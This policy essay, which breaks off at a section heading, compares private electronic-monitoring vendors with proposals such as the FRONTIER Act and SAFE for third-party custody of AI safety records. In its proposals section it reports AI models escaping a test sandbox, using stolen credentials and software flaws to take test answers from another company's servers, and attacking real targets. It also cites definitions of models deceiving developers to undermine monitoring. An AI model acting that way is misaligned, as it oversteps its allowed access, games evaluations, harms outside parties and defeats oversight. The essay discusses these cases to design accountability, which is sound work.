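# Private custody of monitoring data: the record of outsourced electronic monitoring and the case for third-party custody of AI safety data

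## Electronic monitoring, AI safety data and the question of who holds them

Electronic monitoring is the tracking of a person under court, probation, parole or immigration supervision with an ankle device, a phone app or an alcohol sensor. In the United States, public bodies usually order it, and private companies (vendors) often supply the devices, staff the monitoring centres and store the location data. This arrangement has a documented history of failures, which is now relevant to AI safety data. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, keep the records that show how safe those models are. Several bills and industry schemes would move some of those records to an outside body. Would a contractor holding them in place of the developer fail in the ways that monitoring vendors have?

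In both electronic monitoring and AI safety, a private party holds information that a public body needs. A monitoring vendor keeps records about the people it monitors, while an AI developer currently keeps records about its own product. A third-party custodian, separate from both the developer and the government, would store AI safety data and control who may see it. This would bring AI closer to the monitoring arrangement.

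### From a location reading to an officer's decision

A judge may release a man before trial on condition that he stay away from the street where the complainant lives. An officer or a vendor's employee straps a device to his ankle and marks the street as a forbidden zone in the vendor's software. At set intervals, the device works out its position from Global Positioning System (GPS) signals and sends the reading over a mobile phone network to the vendor's server, along with the time and the state of the battery and strap. The vendor controls all of this except the phone network and the charging of the battery, which is up to the man.

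The server stores the reading and compares it with the zone. If the position falls inside, the software alerts the vendor's monitoring centre. An operator there may ring the man, wait for the next reading, close the alert as an error or pass it to the agency. Many alerts are false, so this screening is useful. It is also the first step that involves human judgement, and the operator works for the vendor, under whatever protocol the contract sets.

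A public official becomes involved only at this point, when a pretrial or probation officer reads the alert and decides whether to call the man, ask the judge for a warrant or do nothing. The officer has the authority to decide, but works from a map and a list of times that the vendor's software displays. The public body therefore controls the order at the start and the decision at the end, while the vendor controls nearly everything in between. If a reading never reached the server, or an operator closed a real alert by mistake, the officer would see no sign of a problem.

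Other devices record less. Older radio-frequency units only register whether the wearer is near a base station at home. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses several methods in its programme for people it has not detained, according to the New York news outlet Documented (2025). GPS devices on the ankle or wrist track movement in real time, a phone app called SmartLINK confirms identity and location at check-ins, and scheduled calls match the person's voice to a voiceprint. Of the 11,799 people in the programme in New York in August 2025, 9,413 used the app and 1,866 wore ankle monitors.

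### What a vendor may take on

Electronic monitoring involves four jobs that a contract can separate: supplying the hardware, handling alerts, storing the data and supervising the person. How much of this a vendor does varies widely by place. *People on Electronic Monitoring* (Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler, 2024), a study for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy organisation, gives the fullest account. It found that in Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, a county department ran the programme itself, with 1,211 people on monitors during 2019 at a cost of $617,412. Virginia's corrections department hired a company, Track Group, to provide a phone app that runs check-ins automatically and sends the results to the department's staff without passing through a vendor operator. The app handled 11,000 cases in 2022.

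At the other extreme, the vendor does almost everything. In many local arrangements the company enforces the terms and reports violations to the judge, and one local official told Zhang and colleagues that people on monitors are "under the jurisdiction of the company". Senator Warren's office (2024) similarly complained, in a letter to the head of Securus Monitoring, a large vendor, that some vendors set the rules people live by and that their employees decide who may leave home for work or a medical visit. The letter relies partly on the Vera study, so the two are not independent sources, though the study's interviews with officials are evidence in their own right.

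A state agency may also contract supervision out to a community corrections facility, which then hires a vendor for the monitoring. Some agencies tell people to find their own vendor. Sometimes a bail bond agent orders the device, with no public body involved. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this patchwork makes it hard to tell where public jurisdiction ends and private control begins.

The four jobs in electronic monitoring differ in how closely they compare with AI. A third-party custodian of AI safety data would, by definition, store it. Handling alerts is fairly similar to deciding which events to report to the authorities. Supplying ankle hardware and supervising people day to day have no obvious counterpart. A vendor's failure is therefore good evidence about custody if it arose in storing data or passing on alerts, but much weaker evidence if it arose from a bad strap or an abusive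 case worker.

### The size of the market and the companies in it

No national survey or reporting rule covers the number of people on monitors. The Pew Charitable Trusts made the previous national count in 2015 by surveying 11 vendors. For the Vera study, Zhang and colleagues instead collected figures from public agencies in all 50 states and more than 500 counties, and from the federal courts, the Federal Bureau of Prisons and ICE. They estimated that 254,700 adults were on electronic monitoring in 2021, nearly five times the 2005 figure. About 150,700 of them were in the criminal system, split fairly evenly between local and state programmes with a smaller federal share, and 103,900 were under ICE. Use was heaviest in the Midwest, where state and local programmes monitored 65 people per 100,000 residents, compared with 19 in the Northeast.

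ICE's numbers then jumped to 360,000 in 2022, which probably took the national total close to half a million. Enrolment in ICE's programme later fell. Kocher, in *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*, put its peak at about 375,000 near the end of 2022 and described enrolment as remarkably flat since July 2023. The 2026 figures fit that description. *Immigration Quick Facts*, published by TRAC, a research centre that compiles government immigration records, showed 180,701 people in the programme in the spring, and the contractor, GEO Group (2026), gave a figure of about 184,000 on its August earnings call. Adding the 2021 criminal-system count to the August figure gives a national total of roughly 335,000 people. This is a loose estimate, because the criminal-system count is five years old and was rising when Vera measured it.

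The growth in 2026 has been in ankle monitors. GEO Group put the number of people ICE had on them at about 17,000 in early 2025, and the trade publication Biometric Update put it at about 24,000 by the middle of that year. Kocher (2026), citing ICE's own release, reported in *ICE Arrests and Detention Numbers Decline in Early February, Latest Data Show* that the count had passed 42,000 by February 2026. By August GEO Group put it at about 54,000, or just under 30 percent of everyone in the programme. The share on GPS devices has changed sharply before, falling from nearly 63 percent of ICE's monitored population in 2019 to under 2 percent in March 2023, by which time the phone app had largely replaced them.

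This shift matters for custody even though the number of people monitored has stayed roughly the same. An ankle monitor records location continuously, while an app records it only at each check-in, so the contractor is probably collecting far more location data.

In November 2025 GEO Group forecast that ICE would be monitoring 465,000 people within two years, up from 181,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *GEO Group Sees Ankle Monitor Growth in Trump Immigration Push* (2025). Nine months later the total had barely moved. Michigan Public's *Private prisons announce $1.4 billion in revenue as immigration detentions climb* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, George Zoley, now sees the end of protected immigration status for Haitians as a likely source of growth, and expects most of the people added to wear ankle monitors. GEO sells the monitoring and made these forecasts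 to investors.

GEO Group, a private prison company, owns BI Incorporated, which Zhang and colleagues identified as the largest monitoring provider in the country, with 385,000 people on its systems at the time, almost all under the ICE contract. BI has run ICE's programme since 2004 with what Biometric Update calls a virtual monopoly, and its current two-year contract is worth up to $1 billion. *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (Terpstra, 2026) found that the move away from the cheaper app is bringing the company significant revenue. However, GEO Group's revenue from monitoring and supervision fell about 3.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, because the new ICE contract pays lower prices and the costlier mix of devices and services only partly offset the drop.

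Outside immigration, the field is more mixed. Securus Monitoring belongs to Aventiv Technologies. The other large companies in the 2015 survey included Attenti, Sentinel Offender Services and Track Group, and the 11 companies surveyed held an estimated 99 percent of the market. Small local vendors have multiplied since then. Zhang and colleagues found that a former counselling centre had become the dominant provider across Ohio, and that the main vendor in many counties was tiny, in some cases a single former police or corrections officer. They cite market reports projecting that the North American business would grow from $850 million in 2019 to nearly $1.2 billion in 2023. A vendor may therefore be a listed company with a billion-dollar federal contract or one person with an office, and a county's ability to check on it varies accordingly.

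### What AI safety data consists of, and why developers hold it

AI safety data includes several kinds of record. Evaluation results come from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Incident reports describe harmful events or serious breaches, and near-miss reports describe events that could have caused harm but did not. Logs record what users asked, what the model produced and what it did on a computer. In internal risk assessments, a developer's staff argue that a model is or is not safe enough to release.

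The same material can also be sorted by subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorts what its members share with one another into three categories in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The first is flaws in the models, such as "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The second is threats from people trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously. A single discovery can appear in several kinds of record. For example, a dangerous capability might appear first in an evaluation, then in a risk assessment, and months later in the logs of a user who has also found it.

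Developers hold nearly all AI safety data because it is a by-product of building and running the models. For example, an employee might test an unreleased model on a set of hacking tasks and see it get further than anyone expected. The test runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the transcript goes into the developer's storage. A safety team reads the transcript and decides whether it shows an incident, a near miss or neither. Managers and lawyers then decide whether anyone outside the company needs to know.

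A legal duty to report arises late in this sequence, if at all. Under frontier AI laws and bills, a critical safety incident is a serious event that a developer must report, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the loss of control of a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as typically running one way, from industry to an authority, and beginning only when an event meets a defined threshold. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead the response. The Forum prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and other warning signs below the threshold. It represents companies that would have to file the reports, so its preference for narrow triggers is unsurprising, but it is hard to dispute that the information starts with the developers.

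Outside testers and government institutes do keep the results of tests they run themselves, and a business that runs a downloadable model on its own machines keeps its own logs. But these are only part of the data, and a regulator who wants the rest must ask the developer for it. That regulator is in one respect worse placed than a county with a monitoring contract, because it may not know that a given evaluation took place. The county knows whom it has ordered to wear a device and can notice that a name is missing.

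### Three tests for an accountability gap

An accountability gap is a point where the holder of the data can fail and the public body might not learn of the failure, could not prove it, or could not impose a consequence for it.

The man barred from the street in the earlier example walks past the complainant's house on a Saturday, during a six-hour period when the vendor's server isn't processing readings. No alert goes out. The server is working again by Sunday, but the map shows a gap that a flat battery could equally have caused.

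The county can learn of the failure if the contract requires the vendor to report outages and the vendor complies, or if the county can check for itself when each device last reported. Otherwise, it depends on the complainant happening to see the man outside, and even then it will probably ask first about him and his battery.

If an officer does suspect the server, the county would need the system logs to prove whether the readings failed to arrive or arrived but were not processed. The vendor holds those logs too. The county needs a right to copy them, someone who can interpret them, and a retention period long enough that they still exist when it asks.

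If the county has the logs, it can dock the vendor's fee or end the contract, provided that the contract allows it and another company could take over the devices without a lapse in monitoring. If no other company has bid for the work, the county may be unable to impose the penalty in practice.

An outage can occur without an accountability gap. If the vendor had phoned the county within the hour, handed over the logs and accepted a deduction, it would have passed all three tests, even though the complainant would have been in just as much danger that afternoon. A contract can also contain a gap for years before anything goes wrong. The tests apply to AI with little change. If a custodian's archive lost a month of near-miss reports, a regulator would need the same notice, the same logs and the same power to penalise, but there would probably be no complainant to raise the alarm.

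The first test also affects how far anyone can trust the historical record. Audits, lawsuits and news reports capture only the vendor failures that somebody outside the company discovered. Any tally of known cases is therefore probably too low, and nobody can estimate from the tally how many failures are missing.

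## Proposals to place AI safety data outside the developer

Most proposals for outside oversight of frontier developers specify who may see AI safety data. Fewer would place the data, or even a copy, with a third party. An outsider without a copy depends on the developer to have kept the record.

SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which, according to OpenAI, two of its models escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face would have had its own server logs, but OpenAI presumably had nearly all the other records, including transcripts of what the models did and the sandbox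 settings. The incident raises the questions of who else could have seen those records and whether anyone but OpenAI could have kept them.

### Five arrangements for holding the records

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the original transcripts, and an inspector reads them on the developer's premises or on a computer the developer controls. The inspector keeps a report but no copies of the transcripts. If the developer later deletes the transcripts, nobody can check the report against them.

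An assessor that keeps its own records copies the material that supports its conclusions and stores it for a fixed period. The developer still has the original, and a law or contract determines which officials may open the assessor's copy. A regulator could compare the two sets to see whether the developer had altered or lost anything.

When the government holds the report file, the developer writes an account of the event and sends it to an agency, which keeps it and controls which officials read it. The transcripts stay with the developer unless the agency has the power to demand them and uses it.

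In an industry exchange, companies join a shared body and send it their reports. Each company keeps its own logs, while the exchange holds the reports and passes on what it thinks members should know. Government agencies may have no right to see the reports or the logs.

Finally, a government can set up a repository and pay a company or non-profit to run it. Those who submit reports keep the originals, the contractor holds the copies, and the contract determines who may open them. This arrangement most resembles electronic monitoring, in which a county orders the tracking and a vendor runs the server. Aviation and software security have databases of this kind. The two most detailed AI proposals, a bill in the US House of Representatives and an industry draft, use other arrangements.

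Only some of these proposals count as third-party custody, which requires someone other than the developer or the agency to store the data. That excludes an inspector who stores nothing and an agency that stores reports itself. The record of monitoring vendors is therefore most relevant to the proposals for an assessor, an exchange or a contractor.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and its two reviews

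The U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), combines on-site inspection, an assessor with its own records and a government file of reports. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

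The bill has not become law. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Unenacted bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors may well have to reintroduce theirs.

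The bill sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It becomes a large frontier developer if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

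Under the bill, all frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following it. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create.

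A company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a tier. A company that spent $20 billion on AI over three years but had only $4 billion in revenue would stay in the middle tier. Its auditor could examine its records, but no outside party would be required to keep them.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers found ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, new models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend coverage to them.

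The annual audit checks whether a developer followed its framework, while the IVO assesses whether the developer's measures are adequate. If a developer promised in its framework to test for help with biological weapons before each release, the auditor would check that it ran the test. The IVO would judge whether the test and the developer's response to the results were good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

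That standard also limits what an IVO would collect. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model evading control. An IVO would have little reason to keep records of smaller frauds or biased decisions, so its archive would cover only part of a developer's AI safety data.

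The first archive might also not exist until eighteen months or more after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer could wait up to a year after the first IVO with spare capacity received its licence.

### Who may copy the evidence, and who must keep it

Section 4(c)(1) of the bill gives the annual auditor access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But it also lets the developer require review on its own premises and restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials, to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

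For an event like the sandbox escape, an auditor might read the transcripts in a room at the company and leave without any notes. The audit report would have to describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The developer would have to keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years, but Section 4 has no such requirement for the transcripts. An investigator might later find a complete report that refers to evidence neither the auditor nor the developer still has.

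Developers have a reason to limit copying. A file showing how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and an auditor with several clients would accumulate several companies' secrets. The text allows a ban on removing such a file from the premises, which seems easy to defend, but it also allows a ban on taking notes about whether the developer ran its promised tests, which is much harder to justify.

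For IVOs, by contrast, section 5(l) requires both the IVO and the very large developer to keep an unredacted copy of every assessment report, along with "materials supporting the report", for at least five years after the assessment. Section 5(n) requires both to give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to these records on request. An official who distrusted the developer's copy could therefore request the IVO's.

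A developer probably couldn't get round this by forbidding the IVO to copy anything. Section 5(e)(2) allows security protocols, but they must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Section 4(c)(1) mentions copying and retention, but section 5(e)(2) does not, and courts usually treat such a difference within one statute as deliberate. A protocol that stopped an IVO from obeying section 5(l) would also hardly be reasonable. The developer could probably still insist on encryption or on storage in a particular secure facility, though the second copy would be much less useful if the facility belonged to the developer.

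The bill also doesn't define "materials supporting the report." If an IVO read a hundred transcripts and cited six, the six would plainly qualify, but it is unclear whether the other 94 would. An investigator might need those 94 if the IVO missed something. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which would be difficult if the IVO had kept only the evidence that supported its conclusions. The same uncertainty would apply to any specialist firm the IVO hired, since subcontractors take on the IVO's obligations for the work they do.

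Section 5(p)(2)(A) sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that violate certain subsections, but not (l), on keeping records, or (n), on opening them to officials. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance with any part of section 5, though an order does little once the records are gone. An IVO that failed to meet the same duties would risk losing its licence.

The omission may be a drafting mistake. The list of offences includes subsection (k), but that subsection lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, and a developer could hardly violate it. The record-keeping requirement may have been subsection (k) in an earlier draft. The bill also refers to lettered subsections of section 2, although the definitions there are numbered. Congress could easily fix the omission, but as the text stands, a developer would face no fine under section 5 for destroying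 its copy.

The outside copy would matter most if the Secretary of Commerce tried to stop a model. Section 8 allows a provisional order against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order lapses after at most 45 days. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary needs a written finding with a factual basis. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must also show that adequate evidence supports the provisional order. The Secretary would have little time to get transcripts from a company that is fighting the order. An IVO might already have some of them, but only if the company was in the top tier.

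### Redacted and full copies

The bill's rules on redacting the annual audit seem to conflict. The developer publishes a redacted report and sends that version to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and any state attorney general who has signed up to receive it. Section 4(c)(5) lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General see the report on request, but only in redacted form. Section 4(f)(2)(C), however, requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

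These rules are compatible. The audit report is a publication under section 4, so the general rule on redactions applies to it, and section 4(c)(5) refers back to that rule. The Under Secretary would therefore receive both the redacted and the full report. A developer might argue that the specific paragraph on audits overrides the general rule, but a right to request a redacted copy doesn't prevent anyone from sending a full one. Oddly, the Attorney General, who would have to bring a case over a violation, would have only the redacted report.

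An IVO would send its complete assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would then publish a redacted version and send it to the Attorney General and the states. If any of these officials thought the redactions too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review them. The Attorney General could also ask for the full report and the material behind it. Section 5(j) gives the states a redacted copy, but section 5(k) lets them sign up for the IVO's reports and does not mention redaction, so regulations would have to settle which version they get.

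| Record | Under Secretary | Attorney General | States that sign up | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit report | Redacted and full | Redacted | Redacted | Summary and redacted report |
| Evidence behind the audit | No specific right | No specific right | No specific right | None |
| IVO assessment report | Full, directly from the IVO | Redacted; full on request | Redacted, possibly full | Summary and redacted report |
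| Evidence behind the assessment | On request | On request | No specific right | None |
| Critical safety incident report | Full | No specific right | Full, subject to regulations | None |

### Incident files held by governments

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would hold reports of critical safety incidents. The bill defines these to include theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers would report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, and members of the public could do so too. Large developers would also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

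The file would contain descriptions of incidents rather than evidence. An incident report must give the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else regulations require. Section 4 does not require the developer to send the logs or even to preserve them after an incident. The public's right to submit reports helps a little, because someone like Hugging Face could describe the break-in from the victim's side if the developer stayed silent, but it would not have the transcripts.

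Within the Commerce Department, only staff with a specific need to know could open the reports. State attorneys general could sign up to receive them. Congress and the president would get a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

Some state laws already place AI safety records outside the developer. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires published frameworks and incident reports to the state. Neither law creates a private custodian for the underlying evidence.

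The federal bill would probably displace these laws. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The clause appears to cover existing statutes despite the word "new", because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the closely related state laws it targets. A state such as California could then lose the power to demand its own reports and depend on copies from the federal government.

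### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The industry draft, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations that formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. Four days later, SiliconANGLE reports, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that had internet access because of a configuration error. The alliance published the draft on 4 August through the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and one of them was the victim of the July break-in.

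Under the draft terms quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report cases in which an AI system enters or exploits another party's system without permission or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses and any system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authorisation. These duties would apply even if members had believed the target was a simulation. This rule fits the events of that summer, when models in tests reached real systems.

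Members would also preserve the prompts, the records of the agent's steps and tool use, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. For incidents, this preservation rule is stronger than anything in the FRONTIER Act, although SAFE is voluntary and a member could presumably leave.

Members would send SAFE a confidential report and later publish a factual account where appropriate, but they would preserve the evidence themselves. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the harness, the software through which a model takes actions, to an aircraft's flight recorder. He told Axios that experts with access to these recorders could choose better controls for the industry. He was describing access after an accident, which doesn't require SAFE to store the recordings. SAFE would probably hold a central file of reports, while the logs would remain spread among the companies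 that ran the agents.

Those companies often did not develop the model. If a bank runs an agent on its own systems using another company's model, the bank may have the harness logs. SAFE could therefore collect useful reports about commercial agents even if the models' developers never joined. Its members already include firms that use AI at scale. SiliconANGLE lists BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, and reports that Uber runs a system for reconstructing what agents did across more than 200,000 sessions a day.

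In internal tests, by contrast, the developer runs the harness itself. When the alliance published the draft, it had more than 120 members, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined. All three share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. If SAFE had existed in July, Hugging Face could have told SAFE what happened on its own servers, but OpenAI would have had no duty as a member to explain how the models got out. Cybersecurity Dive considered it unclear how much support the guidelines would attract, and noted the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic.

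The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposes neutral operation and independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. This would make SAFE independent of any one developer, but less independent of the reporting companies as a group, since the draft invites AI developers, cloud providers and other businesses to take part. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers".

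The alliance chose this design because it thinks companies may be more open with a body that looks for lessons than with one that looks for someone to punish. It modeled the design on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Yet the draft gives companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose, so a member company's lawyer may still advise writing as little as possible. SAFE remains a proposal, and in September the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a current request for comments.

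### Assurance levels and incident hubs

Two other kinds of proposal concern how much an auditor can verify and where people outside the developer can send what they find.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers can put more trust in the result of a higher-level audit, but a higher level doesn't by itself move the records outside the developer. An auditor could watch a developer's systems all year through a secure connection and have no records once the developer cut it off. Still, deception is easier to resist with a copy that the developer cannot change, so the higher levels give auditors a reason to seek some custody of the records.

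Incident hubs would collect a different kind of record, one that often originates outside the developer. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, recommends a central hub to sort and coordinate reports of flaws in AI systems. CRFM also offers a standard report form and legal wording that developers could use to protect good-faith researchers. A researcher who found a way past a model's safeguards, for example, would write it up and send it to the hub, which would pass a copy to the companies affected.

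Many models can share a flaw, but a report to one developer doesn't reach the others. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SAFE fully addresses this problem. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. Receiving organisations ask for different information and have different rules on sharing it, so researchers have to distribute reports themselves. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. A hub for flaw reports could fix much of this, and would keep an independent record that a developer had been warned. It would not contain the developer's own evaluations or internal risk assessments unless the developer chose to send them.

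MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, already operates something close to a hub. In October 2024 it launched a scheme in which organisations submit AI incidents and a trusted group receives protected, anonymised data about them. MITRE is neither a developer nor a government agency, so it fits the definition of a third-party custodian better than most of the proposals do. But submission is voluntary, and anonymising an incident removes details that a regulator would need to hold a company to account. MIT also lists MITRE among several coordinators that are not widely known to the public.

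The schemes below are ordered roughly from the closest to third-party custody to the furthest. The IVO comes first because it would be legally required to keep evidence as well as reports. MITRE's is the closest scheme that already exists.

| Scheme | Who holds the original | What an outsider holds | Who may open the outside copy | How close to third-party custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Very large developer | IVO keeps its report and supporting materials for at least five years | The IVO; the Under Secretary and Attorney General on request | Closest, but limited to evidence behind the IVO's own reports |
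| MITRE's incident sharing | Organisation that submits the incident | MITRE holds the submission | MITRE; a trusted group sees anonymised data | Close, for voluntary incident reports |
| SAFE draft | Company that ran the agent | SAFE holds reports; members preserve the evidence | SAFE, which shares findings; agencies only observe | Close for reports, weak for evidence |
| Stanford CRFM's central organisation | Often the researcher who found the flaw | The hub would hold flaw reports | The hub and the parties it notifies | Partial; it would hold few of the developer's own records |
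| FRONTIER Act incident file | Developer | Commerce Department holds reports | Officials with a need to know; states that sign up | None; the government is the holder |
| California and New York laws | Developer | State holds incident reports | State officials | None; the government is the holder |
| Annual audit under the FRONTIER Act | Large developer | Under Secretary gets the full report; the auditor may keep no evidence | Under Secretary; others see a redacted version | Access only |
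| AI Assurance Levels | Developer | Depends on the terms of the audit | Depends on the terms of the audit | Access only, unless the auditor also keeps copies |

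## Whether the holder reports what it knows

A second copy of the evidence is useful to a regulator only if someone reads it or the holder reports what it shows. Storing a record and reporting it are separate duties, so a contract can require a company to keep every location reading for years without requiring it to send any to a judge. A duty to report may cover the raw data, such as a list of times and positions, or only the holder's judgment of the data, such as a statement that the monitored person complied. An official who receives only the statement can't tell whether the holder read the data or interpreted it correctly.

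In two Louisiana cases, a vendor's system recorded violations that no official heard about. The first happened when the state barely regulated monitoring companies, and the second happened after the state had passed two laws to make them report violations.

### The Rayburn case

In August 2021, sheriff's deputies in West Feliciana Parish arrested Marshall Rayburn on charges of raping his wife, Peggy, who filed for divorce within days. He posted $100,000 bail. His release conditions required him to stay away from her, and he wore a GPS ankle monitor with an exclusion zone around her house. An employee of American Electronic Monitoring, a company in Tupelo, Mississippi, was responsible for watching the alerts.

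Nakamoto (2024), in *Unsupervised ankle monitors leave public at risk from coast to coast*, reconstructed what the device recorded. Tracking began on 28 August, and the system lost contact with the device the next day. On 1 September it logged Rayburn entering the zone five times in under four hours. He entered again on 8 September and on 18 September, when he came within 300 feet of the house. On the evening of 20 September the system logged three more entries in half an hour, the last at 9:24, and lost his location five minutes later. He had wrapped the device in aluminium foil. He then shot his wife and a neighbour who had come to help, and killed himself. The neighbour survived. Prosecutors say that the police heard about none of the ten zone entries the system had logged in under three weeks.

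A grand jury charged two monitoring companies, the owner of one and an employee, Deborah Shirley, with negligent homicide (WBRZ, *In rare move, grand jury charges ankle-monitoring companies, employees*, 2022). An appeals court dismissed the charges, but in June 2024 five of the seven justices of the Louisiana Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead, without deciding whether anyone was guilty, according to the TV station KATC. One dissenting justice, Genovese (2024), wrote in *State of Louisiana v. Deborah Shirley* that Shirley had fallen asleep on the night of the killing and that this was ordinary carelessness, not a crime. That may be right about that night, but it doesn't explain why nobody reported the alerts of 1, 8 and 18 September.

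District attorney Sam D'Aquilla argued at a November 2025 hearing that the company knew Rayburn was in a restricted area. But he also acknowledged that in 2021 the companies had hardly any standards or laws telling them how to operate, according to WBRZ's *Prosecutors outline 2021 St. Francisville Rayburn case failures in ankle-monitor hearing* (2025). WBRZ's *Ankle monitor employee pleads no contest to negligence after St. Francisville murder-suicide* (2026) reports that Shirley eventually pleaded no contest to a lesser charge, negligent injury. She received a suspended 90-day sentence, according to *Holding Accountability’s Ankle* (2026), from the local radio station Talk 107.3. A no-contest plea brings a conviction without an admission of guilt or a trial, so no jury heard what Shirley saw on her screen or what the company had told her to do about it. D'Aquilla said at the time that the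 two companies would stand trial on 14 September.

### What Louisiana changed

The legislature responded with Act 746, which took effect in January 2025. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 746 (HB 874)* (2024), the act required a monitoring company to report presence in an exclusion zone, tampering, loss of battery power or loss of communications to the court and the bail agent within one day. A company that intentionally withheld or delayed a report faced a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months' imprisonment for those responsible and a five-year ban from the business. Nakamoto asked the other 49 states and the District of Columbia about their laws, and nearly all that replied had no way to hold a monitoring company criminally liable.

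Act 746 also made the monitoring company the first recipient of the device's alerts. The earlier statute had required state agencies to write rules sending alerts to a judge or a law enforcement agency. Given D'Aquilla's description of 2021, those rules may never have worked in practice. But under the act, the vendor would judge alerts before they reached a public official.

A second law, Act 416, shortened the deadline starting in August 2025. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 416 (SB 95)* (2025), companies must report the four events immediately, and at most 30 minutes after verifying them. They must send the reports to police and prosecutors as well. The act also requires companies to monitor people actively and send the district attorney daily noncompliance reports.

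However, the same law changed when the one-day limit starts. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 95* (2025) replaces the company's "receipt" of a notice of violation with its "verification". There is a reasonable case for this, because GPS readings drift and a bad one could send police to the home of a man who is asleep in bed. But if the company never checks an alert, the limit never starts. If an operator had slept through an alert, the limit would have run under the 2024 wording but not under the 2025 wording. The penalties would probably not have applied under either version, because she would not have intentionally withheld anything.

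### A thousand violations in Baton Rouge

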